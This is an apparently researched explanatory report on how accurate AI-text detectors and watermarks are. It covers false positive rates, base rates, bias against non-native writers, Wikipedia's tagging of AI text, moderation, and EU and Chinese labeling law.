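The larger drop came before chatbots were widely used, around the time machine translation improved greatly. The later drop is small enough to be due to chance. The trend also differed by native language. With the Qwen classifier, the F1 for Japanese authors fell from 0.76 to 0.46 over the three periods, while Chinese authors remained about as easy to identify. The native-language labels are uncertain because Utami and Sasano inferred them from authors' names and institutions.

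Chatbots could nevertheless speed up the trend. When models rewrote the abstracts, the average F1 fell by 0.15 to 0.35, a larger drop than between the earliest and latest periods. Current use would probably cause a smaller drop, since many authors use a model only for some passages or not at all.

None of these studies follows people who write without AI, so they can't show whether such people are picking up the models' style. A detector that flags more of the recent texts may be right if the change comes from AI editing, but it will falsely accuse people who have adopted the style themselves.

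## How often is a flagged text really machine-written?

Most flags from the best current detectors are correct on ordinary English text. The share depends on the detector's false positive rate, how common AI text is among the texts it checks, and whether human writing polished by a model counts as AI text.

### The share of AI text

Many universities use Turnitin's software to check student work. At launch, the company claimed that its AI detector caught 97 percent of AI texts and wrongly flagged 1 percent of human ones, according to *Reimagining pharmacology education*. Suppose a detector with these rates checks 10,000 essays, of which 1,000 are AI-generated. It flags 970 of the AI essays and 90 of the 9,000 human ones, so 970 of its 1,060 flags, or 91.5 percent, are correct.

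If only 100 of the 10,000 essays are AI-generated, the detector flags 97 of them and 99 of the 9,900 human essays, so only 49.5 percent of its flags are correct. An honest student still has a 1 percent chance of a false flag. The flags are less reliable only because there are fewer AI essays.

If *p* is the share of texts that are AI-generated, *d* the detection rate and *f* the false positive rate, then

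share of flags that are correct = *pd* / (*pd* + (1 − *p*)*f*).

The table assumes a detection rate of 97 percent. It includes a false positive rate of 4 percent because Turnitin later acknowledged that the rate could be up to four times its original figure in some cases.

| Texts that are AI-generated | Correct flags at a 4% false positive rate | At 1% | At 0.01% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 85.8% | 96.0% | 99.96% |
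| 10% | 72.9% | 91.5% | 99.9% |
| 1% | 19.7% | 49.5% | 99.0% |
| 0.1% | 2.4% | 8.9% | 90.7% |

A lower false positive rate helps most where AI text is rare, and the detection rate matters much less. If 1 percent of texts were AI-generated, a detector that caught only half of them but wrongly flagged just 0.01 percent of human texts would still be correct in 98.1 percent of its flags. Madler's structural classifier caught nearly every AI blog post but wrongly flagged 6.9 percent of human ones, so if one post in ten were AI-generated, only about 62 percent of its flags would be correct.

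AI text now seems common enough in American universities for the upper rows to apply. *AI usage higher among American students, finds Turnitin* (Times Higher Education, 2026) reports that Turnitin rated 19.4 percent of student work at American institutions as more than 80 percent AI-written. The rate was about half as high in Britain and Australia. But the rate in a class that writes its essays under supervision may be far below the national average.

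The share of texts that a detector flags is also not the share that are AI-generated, because it includes false positives and leaves out the AI texts that the detector missed. The corrected estimate is

*p* = (share flagged − *f*) / (*d* − *f*).

At Turnitin's original rates, the correction only lowers 19.4 percent to 19.2. It matters much more when flags are rare. If the same detector flagged 1.5 percent of the texts in a collection, only about 0.5 percent of the collection would be AI-generated, and two of every three flags would be wrong.

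### What a test without errors can establish

A false positive rate of 0.01 percent is hard to confirm because it means one error in 10,000 human texts, so even a large test may contain no errors by luck. If the true rate is *f*, the chance that *n* human texts produce no false positives is (1 − *f*)ⁿ. This chance falls to 5 percent when *f* is about 3/*n*. When a test finds no false positives, statisticians therefore use 3/*n* as an upper limit on the true rate, with 95 percent confidence, which is called the rule of three.

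Pangram made no errors on the 9,687 human texts used by Desai and colleagues, but its true error rate on human texts could still be as high as 0.031 percent, or about one in 3,200. If it had that error rate and detected 97 percent of AI-generated texts, 97 percent of its flags would be correct when 1 percent of all texts were AI-generated. If only 0.1 percent were AI-generated, 76 percent of its flags would be correct.

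Smaller tests leave much more uncertainty about the false positive rate. *AI detectors and the fairness gap*, a post by the British higher education think tank HEPI, mentions a study that found no false positives in 160 student assignments. That result puts the upper limit on the rate at 1.9 percent. At that limit, only about a third of flags would be correct if 1 percent of assignments were AI-generated. Showing that the rate is below 0.01 percent would take about 30,000 human texts with no false positives.

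The rule accounts only for random sampling error. It assumes that the texts are independent and resemble those the detector will check later, so results from 30,000 news articles would be weak evidence of the error rate on student essays.

### Four detectors on the same passages

In *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection*, Jabarian and Imas (2025) compared three commercial detectors (Pangram, OriginalityAI and GPTZero) with a free RoBERTa classifier trained on GPT-2 text. They collected 1,992 human passages from before 2020: 1,000 novel excerpts, 300 news articles, 200 blog posts, 200 Amazon reviews, 192 résumés and 100 restaurant reviews. GPT-4.1, Claude Opus 4, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.0 Flash each generated an equal number of passages, matched to the human ones in content and length.

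Each detector scores passages from 0 to 1. The table shows the errors when passages scoring at least 0.5 count as AI-generated. The miss rates are ranges because they differ among the four models.

| Detector | Human passages flagged | AI passages missed |
|---|---|---|
| Pangram | 0.00% | 1.3% to 2.7% |
| OriginalityAI | 0.11% | 2.7% to 37.3% |
| GPTZero | 0.71% | 0.3% to 2.9% |
| RoBERTa | 95.0% | 0.5% to 1.8% |

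RoBERTa missed few AI passages only because it flagged almost everything. By the rule of three, Pangram's actual false positive rate on passages like these could be as high as 0.15 percent.

#### Short texts

To compare genres, Jabarian and Imas set each detector's threshold separately for each genre to maximize the gap between the detection rate and the false positive rate. At these thresholds, Pangram flagged no human-written novels (about 970 words on average) or résumés (about 790). It flagged at most 0.08 percent of news articles and blog posts, 0.5 percent of Amazon reviews (about 80 words) and 0.75 percent of restaurant reviews (about 130 words). On the reviews, the false positive rate reached 2.4 percent for GPTZero and 2.2 percent for OriginalityAI.

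These are best-case figures, because Jabarian and Imas chose the thresholds on the same passages they used to measure errors. The thresholds also varied widely. Pangram's was 0.002 for restaurant reviews and 1 for novels, so a user with one fixed threshold would get different results. At the usual threshold of 0.5, Pangram flagged no human passages of any length.

For passages under 50 words, the best-case false positive rates were even higher in some genres, reaching 2.5 percent for Pangram and 3.3 percent for GPTZero, both on restaurant reviews. OriginalityAI rejected some of these passages as too short to score, which is reasonable given how little evidence they contain.

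#### Choosing how many false positives to allow

Detectors' scores are not comparable, since a score of 0.7 may mean different things for Pangram and GPTZero. Jabarian and Imas therefore propose that an institution first set a policy cap, the highest false positive rate it will accept. It would then set each detector's threshold to stay within the cap and compare how many AI texts each detector misses.

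| Cap on false positives | Missed by Pangram | Missed by OriginalityAI | Missed by GPTZero |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 1.0% to 2.1% | 7.5% to 51.3% | 100% |
| 0.5% | 0.1% to 0.4% | 0.8% to 23.0% | 100% |
| 1% | 0.1% to 0.3% | 0.4% to 13.7% | 0.2% to 2.9% |

RoBERTa missed more than 99 percent of AI passages at all three caps on the false positive rate. GPTZero went abruptly from missing everything to missing almost nothing because nearly all its scores are close to 0 or 1. Its false positive rate was 0.71 percent at every threshold from 0.1 to 0.9, so it could stay below 0.5 percent only by flagging nothing.

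The sample of 1,992 human passages is too small to test the strictest cap, a false positive rate of 0.01 percent. A single error is a rate of 0.05 percent, so Pangram and OriginalityAI, which made one error each, both exceed the cap. An institution should set the threshold on one sample of its own texts and check the errors on another, which Jabarian and Imas did not do.

Turnitin accepts that it will miss some AI text in order to keep false positives low. Its vice-president of AI, Josh Johnston, told Times Higher Education that the company tests to keep false positives under 1 percent and does not report scores below 20 percent (*‘Inconsistent’ AI detection ‘should prompt assessment rethink’*).

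A cap on the false positive rate limits the risk to honest writers, but it doesn't determine the share of flags that are correct. For 99 percent of flags to be correct, a detector that catches 97 percent of AI-generated texts must have a false positive rate of at most 0.11 percent if one text in ten is AI-generated, and about 0.01 percent if one in a hundred is. An institution therefore needs at least a rough idea of how common AI text is before it chooses a cap.

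### When a model polishes a person's text

*Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity* (Karr, Khvatskii and colleagues, 2026) seems to contradict these results. It reports that Pangram flags 64 to 80 percent of lightly edited texts and 15 percent of recent abstracts that the researchers had not altered. Most of the disagreement comes from what the paper counts as an error.

They collected 642 published abstracts in chemistry, computer science, political science and theology, 306 from 2013 to 2015 and 336 from 2023 to 2025. For each, Gemini 3 Flash produced a rewrite based only on the abstract, a rewrite that also drew on the full article, and a new abstract based only on the article. Pangram 3.2 and GPTZero then scored the originals and the new versions, with a threshold of 0.5.

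| Version | Flagged by Pangram, 2013–15 | Flagged by Pangram, 2023–25 | Flagged by GPTZero, 2013–15 | Flagged by GPTZero, 2023–25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0% | 14.9% | 0% | 8.9% |
| Rewritten from the abstract | 64.4% | 80.1% | 37.6% | 48.5% |
| Rewritten with the article | 80.1% | 82.1% | 45.4% | 51.2% |
| New, from the article | 97.4% | 97.3% | 84.3% | 85.1% |

Neither detector flagged any of the 306 abstracts from before ChatGPT. This matches what Jabarian and Imas found for Pangram, although with a sample this size the true false positive rate could still be as high as 1 percent. In both studies, Pangram missed fewer than 3 percent of texts that a model wrote from scratch.

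#### Two ways to count the same flags

Whether the detectors succeeded on the rewritten abstracts depends on how those abstracts are classified. Pangram flagged 64.4 percent of those from the earlier period. If a rewritten abstract counts as AI text, these flags are correct and Pangram missed the other 35.6 percent. If it counts as the work of a human author who used a model only to polish it, the flags are false positives. Karr and colleagues explain this in an appendix and warn against treating the two sets of rates as parts of one measure of accuracy.

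The definition of "machine-written" can change the share of correct flags more than any improvement in the detector. For example, a conference might receive 1,000 abstracts: 600 written by people alone, 300 written by people and polished by a model, and 100 written by a model. A detector that flags none of the first group, 64 percent of the second and 97 percent of the third would flag 289 abstracts. All 289 flags are correct if any AI wording counts, but only 97, or about 34 percent, are correct if the model must have composed the abstract.

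"Light editing" may also understate what Gemini did. The prompt asked it to rewrite the abstract to sound better and more human-like, with at least some changes, and did not limit it to grammar. Many rules that allow help with grammar would not allow this. The experiment therefore shows that Pangram often flags text a model has rewritten, but not whether it flags text in which a model has only corrected a few mistakes.

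*ChatGPT-polished scientific writing and AI detection* (Du and Koga, 2025) discusses a study of human-written letters that also shows polishing affects detection. Detectors classified 97 to 100 percent of the originals as human. After ChatGPT polished the letters, the detectors flagged 75 to 85 percent of them, but only 15 to 25 percent with high confidence. A simple verdict of "AI" omits that difference in confidence. Pangram has four grades for this reason, but Karr and colleagues reduced its scores to two.

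Adding more grades would not settle which ones should count as AI text. *On the Detectability of LLM-Generated Text* (2025) points out that researchers have no consistent definition of the text they are trying to detect. *Heads we win, tails you lose* (2026) calls the choice between "human" and "AI" a false dichotomy because people also write with a model's help. An institution has to decide which kinds of help it allows before it can say how often its detector is wrong.

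#### Flags on recent abstracts

The 14.9 percent of recent originals that Pangram flagged are not necessarily false positives, because nobody knows which authors used AI. If the detector still wrongly flagged at most 1 percent of human abstracts, as the older sample suggests, at most about three of its 50 flags would be wrong. This assumes that people's own writing has not come to resemble AI text since 2015.

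The rates differed by subject. Pangram flagged 2.1 percent of recent originals in chemistry, 9.6 percent in computer science, 24.1 percent in political science and 26.6 percent in theology. Karr and colleagues link high scores to long words and academic vocabulary. But Pangram flagged no theology abstracts from 2013 to 2015, so the subject's traditional style can't be the whole explanation. Theologians may use AI more than chemists do, or their style may have changed. The vocabulary analysis also pooled originals with Gemini's rewrites, so it can't show that long words cause false positives in human writing.

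#### Where the studies really disagree

GPTZero missed about 15 percent of the abstracts that Gemini wrote from scratch, but at most 2.9 percent of any model's passages in the study by Jabarian and Imas. The generating model and the genre both differed, so it is unclear which made detection harder.

The larger disagreement concerns humanizers, programs that reword AI text to evade detectors. When Jabarian and Imas used StealthGPT, Pangram missed no more than 5 percent of the passages in any genre. When Karr and colleagues ran all their Gemini versions through Undetectable AI, Pangram missed 98.5 percent of the older set and 96.6 percent of the recent one. The two humanizers may work differently, and they processed different kinds of text. Karr and colleagues did not check whether the reworded abstracts kept their scientific meaning, so some might be unusable.

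Humanizers reduce the share of flags that are correct because they hide AI texts from the detector without changing the number of false positives. Suppose 10 percent of texts are AI-generated and a humanizer lowers the detection rate on all of them to 3.4 percent. If the false positive rate is 1 percent, only 27 percent of flags would be correct. If it is 0.01 percent, 97 percent of flags would be correct, but the detector would still miss nearly all the AI texts.

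Karr and colleagues conclude that an honest author who uses AI for editing is more likely to be punished than a cheat who uses a humanizer. Their figures support this for Pangram and the humanizer they tested, provided the institution punishes people based on flags and allows the kind of rewriting Gemini did.

### Errors on non-native writers

A detector can have a low average false positive rate and still have a high one for some groups of writers. *Different Time, Different Language* (Al Ali, Helcl and Libovický, 2026) describes the best-known example, a 2023 study by Liang and colleagues. Liang's team ran seven detectors on 91 essays that Chinese students had written for the TOEFL, a test of English as a foreign language, and 88 essays by American eighth-graders. On average, the detectors flagged 61.3 percent of the TOEFL essays and 5.1 percent of the American ones. All seven flagged the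 same 19.8 percent of the TOEFL essays.

If one essay in ten were AI-generated, 69 percent of flags on the American group's essays would be correct, compared with only 15 percent for the Chinese group, even if these detectors caught every AI essay.

Liang and colleagues attributed the false flags to predictable wording, since a writer with a small vocabulary tends to choose common words. *Computational Approaches to Understanding Large Language Model Impact on Writing* (2025) reprints their test of this, in which ChatGPT changed the essays' word choice. Detectors flagged fewer TOEFL essays after ChatGPT made them sound more like a native speaker's, and more American essays after it simplified them. ChatGPT's editing of the TOEFL essays made human text look more human to the detectors of 2023. Gemini's rewriting had the opposite effect with Pangram and GPTZero in 2026, so the old result is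 a poor guide to current tools.

#### Tests of newer detectors

Al Ali and colleagues repeated the comparison in Czech, with 450 essays by non-native writers and 450 by native schoolchildren. The non-native essays were less predictable than the native ones. A small vocabulary makes a text easier to predict, but grammatical errors make it harder, and Czech has more word endings to get wrong than English. The researchers tested three types of detector, including a commercial one, and found no systematic bias against non-native writers.

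A detector can treat native and non-native writers equally and still be inaccurate. The simplest of the three, which counted words, flagged 8.7 percent of the non-native essays and 6.2 percent of the native ones, a difference that could be due to chance. But it also flagged 80.2 percent of thesis abstracts written before ChatGPT, because its training data had not included that kind of text.

*Style as a Confound* (Park, Jeong and Kim, 2026) compared 135,389 English manuscripts by non-native writers, from 2018 to 2025, with versions revised by native speakers at a professional editing service. Comparing each manuscript with its own revision removed the differences between writers. The table gives the false positive rates of some of the 13 publicly available detectors on manuscripts from before 2023.

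| Detector | Before editing | After editing |
|---|---|---|
| Binoculars | 0.0% | 0.1% |
| DetectLLM-LRR | 0.2% | 0.3% |
| MAGE | 16.7% | 7.6% |
| Fast-DetectGPT | 25.2% | 31.6% |
| RoBERTa | 93.1% | 93.9% |
| Log-rank | 100% | 100% |

Binoculars is strong evidence that a detector can measure predictability without flagging non-native writers if it also estimates how predictable the text should be. Log-rank, which uses only how highly a model ranks each word, flagged every manuscript. Park and colleagues used the detectors as supplied, so log-rank's threshold may simply be wrong for academic writing.

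The same human editing lowered MAGE's error rate and raised Fast-DetectGPT's, so paying for editing would reduce an author's risk of being wrongly flagged by one detector and increase it with the other. But the study had no comparison group of native writers, so it can't show whether any of these detectors has different error rates for native and non-native writers. It also didn't test commercial detectors such as Pangram, GPTZero and Turnitin. One of the three researchers works for Wordvice, the editing company that supplied the manuscripts.

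A broader review appeared in *Discover Education* in October 2026. According to MercoPress' *New Research Raises Questions About the Accuracy of AI Detection Tools* (2026), it covered 90 studies published since 2020 and found false positives, language-related problems, and large differences between detectors. The article gives no error rates from the review and links to the website of a company that sells a detector. A review of that period would combine results for the detectors Liang and colleagues tested with results for much better ones, so its general conclusion is weak evidence about any particular current tool.

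MercoPress also describes a February 2026 test on 192 texts, including student assignments and texts that combined human and AI writing. Originality was 69 percent accurate and Turnitin 61 percent, and both had trouble with the mixed texts. Both scores are far below the results on wholly human and wholly AI passages, so accuracy again depends heavily on how mixed authorship is treated.

Autistic writers, like non-native writers, may face more errors. Chambers and Kelley (2026), in *The misclassification of autistic writing as AI-generated*, ran about 60,000 Reddit posts through a detector, which flagged 1.9 percent of posts from forums for autistic people and 1.5 percent from general forums. The detector was built in 2019 to recognize GPT-2, so the result is a reason to test current tools, not evidence that they have the same bias.

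#### Why a cap should apply to each group

An institution can meet a policy's cap on false positives even when nearly all of them fall on one group of writers. Suppose a group makes up 5 percent of writers, and a detector wrongly flags 10 percent of their human-written texts and none of anyone else's. The overall false positive rate is 0.5 percent, which would satisfy many caps. But if one in ten of the group's texts is AI-generated and the detector catches 97 percent of those, only 52 percent of its flags on the group are correct.

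Checking the false positive rate for each group takes far more data than checking the average. By the rule of three, an institution that wants to show that the rate for its non-native writers is below 0.5 percent needs about 600 texts that it knows they wrote without AI, and the detector must flag none of them.

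## Can detectors moderate online content?

Detectors can estimate how much AI text a website contains and help moderators decide what to check first, but a flag alone is weak grounds for removing a post. An estimate for a whole site can be nearly right even if many individual verdicts are wrong, but each wrong removal harms a writer. Moderators can also consider the page's purpose, the account's behavior, or whether the text has a hidden watermark from the company whose model wrote it.

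### Estimating the share of AI text

Suppose a forum's detector flags 600 of 10,000 posts. If it catches 90 percent of AI posts and wrongly flags 1 percent of human ones, the correction applied earlier to Turnitin's figures gives an AI share of (0.06 − 0.01) / (0.90 − 0.01), or 5.6 percent.

The result depends on both of the detector's error rates on this forum. If the false positive rate there is 4 percent, the same 600 flags imply an AI share of 2.3 percent. If instead the detector catches only 60 percent of the forum's AI posts, the share is 8.5 percent. A platform can measure false positives on its own posts from before ChatGPT, but Ren and colleagues found that a detector's error rate can rise as human writing changes.

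Madler collects several published estimates, which rest on different detectors and different definitions of AI text.

| Texts | Estimated AI share | Detector |
|---|---|---|
| New American newspaper articles | About 9% | Pangram |
| New English Wikipedia articles (2024 study) | More than 5% | GPTZero and Binoculars |
| New English web articles | About half, "primarily" AI-written | Surfer, in the 2025 analysis |
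| Newly crawled web pages | About three quarters, with some AI involvement | Ahrefs' own |

The Wikipedia figure comes from Brooks and colleagues, who set their thresholds to flag 1 percent of older articles. If a detector flagged exactly 5 percent of new articles and caught 97 percent of AI text, the true share of AI-generated articles would be 4.2 percent. If it caught only half, the share would be 8.2 percent.

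The two web estimates come from the search-marketing companies Graphite and Ahrefs. They differ partly because Ahrefs counts a page with one AI-written paragraph and Graphite does not. Neither measures how much AI text people read, since many new pages attract few visitors.

The newspaper study shows why a detector that accurately estimates the overall share of AI-generated articles may still misclassify individual ones. If the rates at which GPTZero disagreed with Pangram's AI and human labels in the study's comparison held for all newspaper articles, GPTZero would flag 8.9 percent of them, almost the same as Pangram's 9 percent. Yet each detector would label as human about a fifth of the articles that the other flagged.

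### How Wikipedia's editors identify AI text

English Wikipedia restricts AI text but relies heavily on volunteers to find it. Since August 2025, administrators have been able to delete a page without the usual discussion if it shows clear signs that nobody reviewed a model's output, such as references that don't exist. A guideline from March 2026 bars editors from using a language model to generate or rewrite articles. It allows basic copyediting of an editor's own text and translation from other editions of Wikipedia, if a person checks the result. Under the guideline, style alone doesn't justify sanctions against an editor.

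Wikipedia editors can put a warning banner on a page that they suspect contains AI text. In *Contextuality and Contradictions*, Morgenstern, Zimmerman and colleagues (2026) collected all 11,882 of these banners from October 2024 to September 2026. About half included a written reason. Editors cited vocabulary, formatting, unusual markup and outline-like structure. They also cited the page's content, assumptions about its author, a vague sense that it seemed artificial, and outside sources such as the AI detector Pangram or Wikipedia's list of signs of AI writing.

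The researchers also asked 74 high school and college students in Vermont to describe AI writing. More than 90 percent of the students thought they could recognize it at least sometimes, but many of the signs they named contradicted one another.

| Cited as a sign of AI | Also cited as a sign of AI | Who disagreed |
|---|---|---|
| Flowery words and long sentences | Plain words and short sentences | Students with one another |
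| Grammatical mistakes | No grammatical mistakes | Students with one another |
| Excessive friendliness | Excessive formality | Students with one another |
| Neutrality and lack of emotion | Enthusiasm and promotional tone | Students with Wikipedia's editors |

Morgenstern and colleagues explain the last contradiction by the setting. Each group notices the tone that is out of place, which is enthusiasm in an encyclopedia and detachment in a conversation between friends. A tag can therefore help Wikipedia even when it is wrong about the author, because promotional text breaks the site's rules whoever wrote it. Enthusiasm would be a poor test of authorship in advertising, where people are supposed to sound enthusiastic.

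Editors' reasons for tagging pages became less informative over time. The share of reasons that named a feature of the text fell from about 80 percent in December 2025 to under 20 percent in September 2026, while the share that pointed to an outside source rose above 80 percent. Of 1,801 reasons that linked to a noticeboard about AI text, 1,475 contained only the link. Someone who wants to fix one of those pages or dispute its tag must look elsewhere to find out what was wrong.

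Meanwhile, the list of possible signs kept growing. The number of distinct signs, *V*, increased with the number of times editors cited any sign, *N*, roughly as

V = K × N^0.59,

where *K* is a constant. Doubling the citations therefore brought about 1.5 times as many distinct signs, whereas a settled checklist would have stopped growing. Most of the new signs were rare. Editors used 212 of the 467 signs only once, and those 212 made up about 1 percent of all citations.

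The researchers did not check who had written the pages, so these results describe editors' habits but cannot show how accurate the tags were. Three editors placed about 70 percent of the tags. When the researchers excluded them, the move toward bare links still appeared, but later.

Publishing the signs of AI writing also helps people hide them. *Humanizer*, a tool with more than 63,400 stars on the software site GitHub, turns Wikipedia's list of these signs into instructions for removing them from AI text.

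### Judging the purpose or the account

Madler explains that Google's policy on "scaled content abuse" covers pages that someone mass-produces mainly to manipulate search rankings instead of helping users, whether "automation, humans or a combination are involved." The policy can therefore prohibit thousands of nearly identical pages written by hired people while allowing a useful AI-written manual. Applying it still requires difficult judgments because a publisher's purpose is rarely clear from a single page.

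YouTube looks for coordinated accounts, unusual upload rates and stories that follow a template. Other platforms have tried milder measures. Axios' *Anthropic's text watermarks signal new front in AI detection* (2026) reports that LinkedIn is testing a button for reporting apparent AI "slop," Substack has built in Pangram's detector, and Snap has stopped promoting AI-generated video in its main feed. Mistakenly labeling a post or ceasing to promote it usually does less harm than mistakenly deleting it, so a platform can take these milder steps on weaker evidence.

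An account's posts together provide more evidence than a single post. Suppose a weak detector catches 30 percent of AI posts and wrongly flags 2 percent of human ones. A moderator could act only on accounts with at least 4 of 20 posts flagged. If the detector's errors were independent from post to post, this rule would catch 89 percent of accounts that post only AI text and wrongly flag 0.06 percent of accounts that post only human text.

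A person whose normal style triggers the detector once will probably trigger it again, so errors are not independent. Upload times and links between accounts avoid this problem because they don't depend on how someone writes. They can mislead in other ways, though. For example, a news agency may post constantly, or several branches of a charity may share an announcement.

### Short posts, translations and honest help

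The main difficulties of online moderation affect each approach differently.

| Difficulty | Detector on one post | Purpose and usefulness | Account patterns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short posts | Little evidence and more errors | A moderator can still recognize spam or a false claim | Many short posts can add up |
| High volume | Even a low error rate produces many false flags | Careful review takes too long | More activity makes patterns clearer |
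| Translation | May flag a person's ideas in a machine's words | A useful translation is acceptable | Bulk translation can resemble spam |
| Honest AI help | May flag polished human work | The help itself is no offense | An ordinary posting pattern raises no suspicion |

On a site with 100 million human-written posts a day, a false positive rate of 0.01 percent would falsely flag 10,000 of them. Even if moderators only review flagged posts, they need time to read them. The detector can still save work by ranking posts, if the platform doesn't treat the ranking as proof.

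Morgenstern and colleagues cite a 2023 test by Weber-Wulff and colleagues, in which fourteen detectors correctly classified, on average, 96 percent of human texts but only 76 percent of human texts that software had translated into English. Newer detectors may do better, but Wikipedia accepts machine translations that a competent person has checked, and no detector can determine from the wording whether that check took place.

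#### Is AI authorship the harm?

Many kinds of abuse do harm whether a person or a model wrote the text. A review by someone who never used the product, for example, is deceptive either way. A platform that removes reviews because they look AI-written will miss fake reviews written by people and may punish a real customer who used a chatbot to correct their English. Purchase records would be much better evidence of whether a review is genuine.

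In other cases, the harm comes from the number of posts or from false identities. A campaign that submits 1,000 comments under invented names misleads officials about how many people hold an opinion. AI makes such a campaign cheaper, but the links between the accounts matter more than whether a person or AI wrote the comments.

Authorship does matter in places that promise readers human writing, such as a magazine that bans AI fiction or a forum for personal experiences. A detector tests for the right thing there. But the rule must still specify whether it bans machine-made ideas, machine-made prose or both, and an accused writer needs a way to offer other evidence.

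### Marking text at the source

AI companies can add a statistical watermark to their models' output so that others don't have to infer authorship from style. The watermark is a pattern in the choice of tokens, with no visible sign or hidden character. *Scalable watermarking for identifying large language model outputs*, the 2024 paper on Google DeepMind's SynthID-Text, describes three parts of such a system. A generator produces a random-looking number, usually from a secret key and the preceding words. A sampling algorithm uses that number to choose the next token. Later, a scoring function tests whether the tokens fit the key.

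In a simplified version of SynthID-Text, the software draws two candidate words according to the model's probabilities. It uses the key and the preceding words to give each candidate a score of 0 or 1, then chooses the one with the higher score, or chooses at random if they tie.

For example, a model might find "overcast" and "grey" equally likely in a sentence about the weather. Half the time, the software draws the same word twice and the key has no effect. The other half, it draws both words, and the winner has a score of 1 in three cases out of four. The average score of the chosen words is therefore

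1/2 × 1/2 + 1/2 × 3/4 = 0.625,

compared with 0.5 for text written without the key. The key favors each word equally often across different contexts, so "grey" still appears about half the time.

The signal weakens when one word is much more likely than the other. If the two words have probabilities *q* and 1 − *q*, the average score is 0.5 + q(1 − q)/2. When only one word can be right, as after "2 + 2 =", the average stays at 0.5. The table shows how many marked texts this simplified system would detect at a false positive rate of 1 percent.

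| Word choices in the text | Both words equally likely | One word has a 90% probability |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 57% | 8% |
| 200 | 89% | 15% |
| 400 | 99.7% | 30% |

Real systems get more signal from each choice by running more rounds, but their detection rates still depend on the text's length and subject. In *OpenAI text watermark detection drops to 17% after 25% of words change*, Rijo (2026) reports that the detector for OpenAI's watermark, textGrain, caught about 80 percent of 200-token psychology passages and 95 percent of 400-token ones, at a target false positive rate of 1 percent. Detection rates for mathematics were substantially lower.

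A watermark has a clear advantage over a detector that judges style. An unusual vocabulary or a second language shouldn't make a match more likely for people who write without AI, since they don't know the key. But people who use a chatbot to improve their English will have its watermark in their text. The Decoder's *OpenAI has a highly accurate ChatGPT text detector but won't release it* (2024) reports that OpenAI had worried about unfair treatment of these writers, and about the number of false positives when checking large volumes of text.

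#### What survives editing

An early design shows how a watermark can survive some editing. In the strict version in *A Watermark for Large Language Models*, a 2023 paper, the preceding token determines which half of the vocabulary is "green," and the model may choose only green tokens. If *g* of a text's *T* tokens are green, the detector computes

z = 2(g − T/2) / √T.

If all 16 tokens in a text are green, z is 4, a score that would occur by chance about 3 times in 100,000. If someone changes 200 tokens in a text of 1,000 green tokens, each change can stop that token and the next one from being green, so at least 600 stay green and z is at least 6.3. The watermark remains easy to detect, but banning half the vocabulary at every step can damage the writing.

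Watermarks designed to preserve quality can lose less of their signal before detection fails. textGrain limits how strongly the key can influence each choice, and *textGrain watermarking is harder to detect* (2026) finds that this design makes detection harder. According to Rijo, the detection rate fell to 17 percent after changes to a quarter of the words. Such edits may do so much damage because each one also changes the context for later words. If each choice depends on the four preceding words, random changes to a quarter of the words leave only 0.75⁵, or 24 percent, of positions with both the word and its context intact.

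Anthropic introduced its watermark for Claude in August 2026 and describes it as a version of SynthID-Text (*How Claude's text watermark works*, 2026). The company expects the mark to survive light editing but not a complete rewrite. A translation by Claude carries the mark because Claude chooses every word, even though the ideas are someone else's.

Stan (2026), in *Claude watermark marks more than the EU AI Act asks*, objects that the watermark marks text Claude has only proofread, which the Act exempts. Anthropic says that correcting grammar and punctuation leaves few word choices for the watermark to use, often too few for it to be detected. These points can both be right, since "proofreading" can mean correcting three commas or rewriting a page. Either way, the watermark is in the wording and can't show who supplied the ideas.

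#### Text without a mark

A missing watermark is not evidence that a person wrote the text. Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content* lists 19 Claude models that supported text watermarks in early December 2026. For six older ones, including Opus 4.6 and Haiku 4.5, the watermark may be unreliable if a developer changes the settings that control random choices. Text that a model generated before it gained support has no watermark.

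OpenAI's coverage is narrower. In October 2026 it announced that it would watermark eligible text from ChatGPT and its coding tool Codex in the EU, but not elsewhere by default. Developers who use its models through the API have to turn the watermark on themselves. People who download an open-weight model can usually skip the watermarking step, because they control the software that chooses the words.

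Someone determined to hide AI use can choose a model that doesn't mark its output or reword the text, while an ordinary user may not think to do so. Techdirt's *The EU Wanted A Deepfake Detector. It Got An AI Scarlet Letter* (2026) argues that marking therefore burdens legitimate users most. This is a strong objection to punishing people for a mark, but it has less force when a platform uses marks only to measure AI use or inform readers.

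Few people can check for a text watermark. Anthropic offers its detector to eligible organizations, such as regulators, news media and educational institutions, and to some businesses. OpenAI limits access to approved researchers and expert organizations. Byrne (2026) reports in *Despite the EU AI Act’s watermarking rule, AI firms struggle to recognise* that the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, who proposed an early watermark while working at OpenAI, was "disappointed" by the lack of effective public tools.

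A platform would also need to check each company's watermark separately, as the news standards body IPTC (2026) points out. False positives would then add up, as they did when Nakajima and Mizuno combined a separate detector for each model.

### What labeling laws require

The EU AI Act gives different duties to the companies that provide AI systems and the organizations that publish their output. Providers must mark generated text in a form that machines can detect. This duty has applied to systems new to the market since August 2, 2026. It has applied to systems already on sale by then since December 2, according to Bristows' *The European Commission's Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content*.

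*Commission publishes Code of Practice on marking and labelling AI-generated content* (European Commission, 2026) describes the code, published on June 10, as a voluntary guide to meeting these legal duties. Anthropic says about 190 organizations have signed it. Companies that don't sign must still follow the Act.

Publishers have a narrower duty to tell readers about AI text. Barnes & Thornburg's *Anthropic Is Now Watermarking Claude's Text* explains that this duty generally applies only to published text that informs the public about certain topics of public interest. It does not apply if a person has genuinely reviewed the text and someone takes legal responsibility for publishing it. A newspaper can therefore publish an article written entirely by a model without a visible label, though the text may still carry a hidden watermark. The Act also exempts personal, non-professional use from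 this duty, so most ordinary social media posts need no label.

California's AI Transparency Act covers images, video and audio but not text, according to CEPA, a policy institute in Washington. China has gone further than California or the EU. Its labeling measures, in force since September 1, 2025, require AI services to add a visible notice to generated text in many settings and a hidden label to the metadata of generated files.

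China's rules also require platforms to check uploaded files for the hidden label and tell readers when they find one. If there is no label and the user hasn't declared AI use, but the platform detects other traces of it, the platform must mark the material as suspected AI content. The hidden label is in the file's metadata, which is lost when someone copies and pastes the text, so for many written posts the platform has only the user's declaration and its own detector.

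## Can detectors verify who wrote a text?

A detector can provide good evidence that a model chose a text's words, and weaker evidence that a model supplied its ideas. It can't show that the named author wrote the text, because a verdict of "human" doesn't identify which person wrote it. In the best-known disputes of 2026, a detector's result usually started the argument or added to it. Evidence from outside the text usually settled the disputes that were resolved.

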